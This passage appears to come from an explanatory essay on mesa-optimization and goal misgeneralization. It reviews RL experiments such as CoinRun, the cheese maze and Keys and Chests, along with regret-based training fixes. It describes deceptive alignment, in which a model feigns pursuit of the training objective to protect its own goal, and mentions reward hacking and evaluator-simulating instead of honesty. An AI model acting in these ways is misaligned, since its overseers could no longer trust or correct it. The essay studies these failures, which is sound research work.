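Demski responded to the exchange by distinguishing search from control. A searcher compares options, while a controller steers events by reacting to them, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. He thought controllers might be less concerning than searchers because they don't plan strategically with a model of the world.

Even without search, though, Demski found a policy that contains its own reinforcement learning algorithm more worrying than a thermostat, because it can adapt to new situations and produce clever behavior nobody has seen before. A reader objected that most reinforcement learning algorithms already look like a thermostat on top of a model, and that Demski was underestimating "deep thermostats". If so, a policy could become dangerously competent without searching.

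Demski also distinguished learning a task from recognizing it. A language model that sees a few sums in its input probably infers that the text is about arithmetic and uses what it learned in training, rather than learning arithmetic from the sums. The memorizing and generalizing predictors of Raventós and colleagues differ in much the same way. Demski reserved the term "mesa-learner" for systems with a general-purpose learning algorithm, and said he had no idea whether the reinforcement learning examples qualified. He first called the results significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, but later revised this to a small amount.

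*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the broadest claim. It counts any inner reinforcement learning algorithm as learned optimization and gives four conditions for one to emerge. The agent's observations must carry information about reward and about its past actions, and the agent must have memory and train on a distribution of tasks. Ordinary training usually meets all four. Even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random square, and an agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its environment.

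These conditions seem too weak. An agent that can see the whole maze and its own position has nothing to find out, whichever square it starts from, so a fixed reaction for each square is enough. Lange and Sprekeler's networks met all four conditions, and some still learned to ignore their experience.

Conjecture concedes that an inner learner isn't the main worry in itself, and that the evidence for learned planning was weak when the essay appeared, because it was purely behavioral. Studies of Sokoban networks have since supplied the kind of internal evidence that the essay asked for. The essay also has a theoretical argument for planning, which starts from a formula in the work of Ortega and colleagues:

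P(a | h) = Σ_θ P(a | θ, h) P(θ | h)

Here h is the history of the level, and P(a | θ, h) is the probability that a is the best action if the hidden rules are θ. A network could approximate the sum by taking a few likely rule sets, working out the best action under each, and choosing the action that does best overall. That would resemble planning. But the network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once, as noted in the essay. The two-lever policy does this. After a win on the left lever, the left lever is best under the only rules still possible, and "repeat after a win" chooses it without any calculation.

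This recipe also leaves out exploration. Like Thompson sampling, it would never pull the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm experiment, although the trained network did. To explore well by planning, a network would have to account for what it will know later, as the equation for V does.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that it may not be useful to ask whether a network is a mesa-optimizer as a yes-or-no question. The essay compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who has no time to explore a tree of moves and relies instead on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. It predicts that today's networks will turn out to combine many heuristics with some elements of search, and that the share of search will grow gradually as networks become more powerful. For example, it predicts that a network trained to choose the most valuable items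 that fit within a weight limit will not rediscover the standard algorithms for that problem.

Their main reason is that a network with a fixed number of layers has little room to repeat a step many times. They say they would have to rethink this for more recurrent architectures. The Sokoban network is recurrent and extends its paths by repeating the same operations, so it doesn't contradict them.

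The table applies the criteria to the policy for two levers, a transformer that solves regression problems by gradient descent, and the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied.

| Criterion | Two-lever policy | Regression transformer | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for options that score well on an explicit objective | No | Arguably: it reduces an error step by step but doesn't compare separate candidates | Largely: routes compete, but there is no known ranking of finished plans |
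| Controls events by reacting to feedback | Yes | No: it only predicts | Partly: it responds to the board but also plans ahead |
| Learns within a level | Yes | Yes | No: the rules are fixed and the board is visible |
| Learns tasks that training hasn't stored | No: there are only two | Yes, within one family of problems | No |

The two-lever policy is the stronger candidate for a mesa-optimizer if the criterion is learning, and the Sokoban network is the stronger candidate if it is search. Both would meet Conjecture's conditions, because Sokoban training also supplies memory, feedback and many different levels. On the gradual view, the two-lever policy does no search and the Sokoban network does a good deal.

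The transformer is the hardest to classify. Gradient descent counts as an optimizer, so a network that runs many steps of it can reasonably be called one too, though the case is much weaker for a network that runs a single step. Mesa-optimization becomes a safety concern when a network chooses actions for their effects on the world, and neither of these networks does that. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* likewise treats long-term planning as the ability that matters most for catastrophic risk.

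### Tracking a reward or carrying a substitute

A policy that receives its reward as an input doesn't need built-in information about what earns reward. The two-lever policy repeats whichever action was followed by a 1, so it works equally well whichever lever is rewarded. If a faulty sensor reported a 1 for the unrewarded lever, the policy would keep pulling that lever.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimizer trained for a long time on diverse tasks has to use the base objective somehow to score well on all of them. They identify three ways it might do so. Training can build the base objective into the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can instead point to information about the base objective that the model has gathered. Or the model can keep a different objective and serve the base objective only to protect its own objective from modification, which they call deceptive alignment.

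If what earns reward changes from level to level, a fixed objective such as "reach red tiles" fails in many levels. The policy has to find out the current goal, so varied rules favor a mesa-objective that points to information in the environment. Such an objective can also have a shorter description, because the environment supplies part of it. But the policy will then pursue whatever that information indicates, even if the information is wrong.

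Deceptive alignment requires much more of the model, which has to understand that training can change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, in an analysis they describe as speculative, that a model whose memory lasts across episodes might work out the base objective before small weight updates can correct the model's own objective. *RL²* resets the memory before each new level, which limits how much a model could accumulate. None of the bandit, maze or Sokoban experiments tests this analysis.

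Whether a model pursues its task or the reward for it is now also a question about current systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, tries to measure reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs. It starts from the premise that a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

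After training, a policy often has no reward signal to track. Jan Leike's essay *What is inner alignment?* defines the problem using this case, which he calls rewardless meta-reinforcement learning. The policy faces a new task in each level and keeps its memory between attempts, as in *RL²*, but it sees only observations, not rewards. The training algorithm adds up the rewards at the end of the level and uses the total to adjust the weights. To do well, the policy has to learn which observations go with reward and store some representation of this in its weights. The policy is misaligned, in Leike's sense, if this implicit reward function doesn't match the desired one on the tasks it meets after training.

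His simplest example is a bandit that returns a list of numbers o instead of a payout. The hidden reward is r = f(o), where f is the same in every level, so the policy has to learn to approximate f. The approximation may be poor for observations unlike those in training.

Suppose each pull returns two numbers and the reward is the first. If the two numbers are always equal in training, a policy that maximizes the second number scores perfectly, as does one that maximizes the average. Now suppose a new level has one arm that returns (3, 1) and another that returns (1, 5). Both policies try the arms and correctly learn which one gives more of what they maximize. They settle on the second arm, which earns a reward of 1 per pull instead of 3.

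In Leike's richer example, a language model trains on a new board game in each episode. Later it plays with people who invent their own games and describe them in an unfamiliar way, perhaps in another language. The model may misunderstand what counts as winning, in which case it can plan very well and still lose. Leike adds that the model could itself cause this change in its tasks. If it used toxic language, it might drive away some players and attract others who like different games, with win conditions it doesn't understand.

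The same could happen with a language model that works from examples in its input. If reinforcement learning has trained the model to infer and pursue the purpose of a set of examples, the model may infer the wrong purpose from an unusual set and then plan to achieve it.

### Agents that kept their skills and missed the goal

Experiments have produced this kind of failure in agents that don't learn within a level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain capable in a new environment but appear to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. The researchers mostly adapted games from Procgen and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents had no memory, and the reward function was correct throughout.

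When the researchers moved the coin in CoinRun from its usual place at the right-hand end, the agent avoided the obstacles, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often, so the success rate alone can be misleading. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and that a standard trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. It suggests that the difference might come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

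Their first maze experiment always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent went to the corner. In another maze, where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, position gave no clue. The researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there. (Leike's essay describes the objects differently, as a yellow star and a red gem, but the preference for color is the same.)

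The "Keys and Chests" game rewards an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

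An agent can fail in these ways without doing any search. The heuristic "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" would explain the CoinRun agent's behavior, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They also point out that these failures and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other. For example, a mesa-optimizer may have the right objective but pursue it by unacceptable means.

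Their training method uses an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. One of their tests is evidence against the idea that the actor searches for situations the critic values highly. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. If it had been searching for high critic values, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

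Langosco and colleagues also offer a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The "agent" explanation averages over the reward functions R the system might be pursuing, and the "device" explanation averages over fixed reactions d to what is directly in front of it. The η terms are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but the agent explanation fits better than the device explanation.

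They tested this on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The measure gave paths that went directly to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being agent-like. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route scored 0.07. But the measure depends only on the path. A table that stored the right move for every square would produce the same direct path and get the same high score, so we can't tell from the label "agent" whether the policy searches internally.

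Other researchers have refined the measurements. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures preference separately from ability, using 5 × 5 mazes in which reaching either of two objects ends the episode. A trained agent took an average of 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement, so a wrong choice is unlikely to come from lack of skill. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains some agents on one goal object and others on two in succession, and tests how well their training history predicts what they will do in new environments. Developers also train language models in several stages, so the order of training may matter for those models too.

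### How much variety breaks a misleading correlation?

The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, more than enough for the skill of finishing levels to generalize, but none of those levels contained evidence against "go to the end". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in new levels, and more randomization helped further.

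In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. Spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The cheese maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a region of the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes with cheese anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

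In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to prevent misgeneralization. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and pursuing the substitute lowers the return in only a share α of training levels. A policy that always pursues the substitute then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return and α is no larger than ε, training can end with that policy. With α = 1%, the policy might average 99% of the maximum return and still do badly wherever the two goals differ.

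They tested this in three grid games, varying the share of informative levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of the games, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were informative. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Given these results and the 2% in CoinRun, there is probably no universal threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to choose levels by regret, which is how far the policy's return in a level falls short of the best possible return there. A policy that runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it isn't. Choosing high-regret levels therefore raises the share of informative levels, even if nobody knows the substitute goal. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture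 of the available levels.

In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods tested led to the right goal when 1% of levels were informative. But in a version of Keys and Chests, the most flexible method did worse than random selection when it had to estimate the best possible return from past play. The policy rarely got a high return in the informative levels, so the method underestimated how much better the policy could do there. Given the exact best return, the same method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of informative levels tested.

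Hidden rules complicate this approach. In the two-lever problem, a player who knows the good lever earns 10 per level, while the best learner averages 9.5 and so has an average regret of 0.5. The guarantee has to allow for such unavoidable losses. A method that selects levels with high regret might also concentrate on levels whose rules are hard to discover instead of levels that expose a wrong goal.

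### What stays the same across levels

Varying the rules helps a policy learn the intended goal only if the variation breaks the correlation between that goal and the substitutes the policy could pursue instead. The interacting version of the grid game has 3.5 billion rule sets, but if the goal is always in the bottom right corner, a policy can learn to discover each level's rules and use them to reach the corner. If the goal is then moved, the same policy will experiment with the tiles, work out a safe route, and still go to the corner. Learning better within the level would get it to the corner sooner but wouldn't redirect it to the goal.

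Each feature that accompanies the goal has to vary separately. Suppose the goal is always a yellow line in the corner. A policy could identify it by any one or more of these three features, which gives seven possible criteria. Moving the goal around rules out the four that involve position and leaves "yellow", "line" and "yellow line". Training can't separate those three until it includes yellow objects that aren't the goal and lines that aren't yellow.

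If the goal varies from level to level, the policy can't store one object as its objective, but it can still rely on something constant to identify the goal. If a legend always shows the goal at the top of the screen, the policy may pursue whatever appears there. In Leike's example, the model plays against a fixed opponent in training, so it might learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses instead of how to win in general.

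Language models can show the same problem. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward that was correct but linked in training to the answer's position in a list of options. Although all the training data were factually and logically correct, the training decoupled the model's written reasoning from the answer it selected.

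Leike proposes detecting when the distribution of tasks has changed and retraining the policy on the new tasks, using a reward that people trust there. Regret-based training also depends on a reliable reward in the levels that separate the goals. But the process that supplies the reward may also be constant across tasks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation in training is correct. Adding more tasks doesn't separate these two goals if the same evaluator scores them all correctly. Separating them requires training cases that the evaluator would get wrong, with the right answers supplied by another source.
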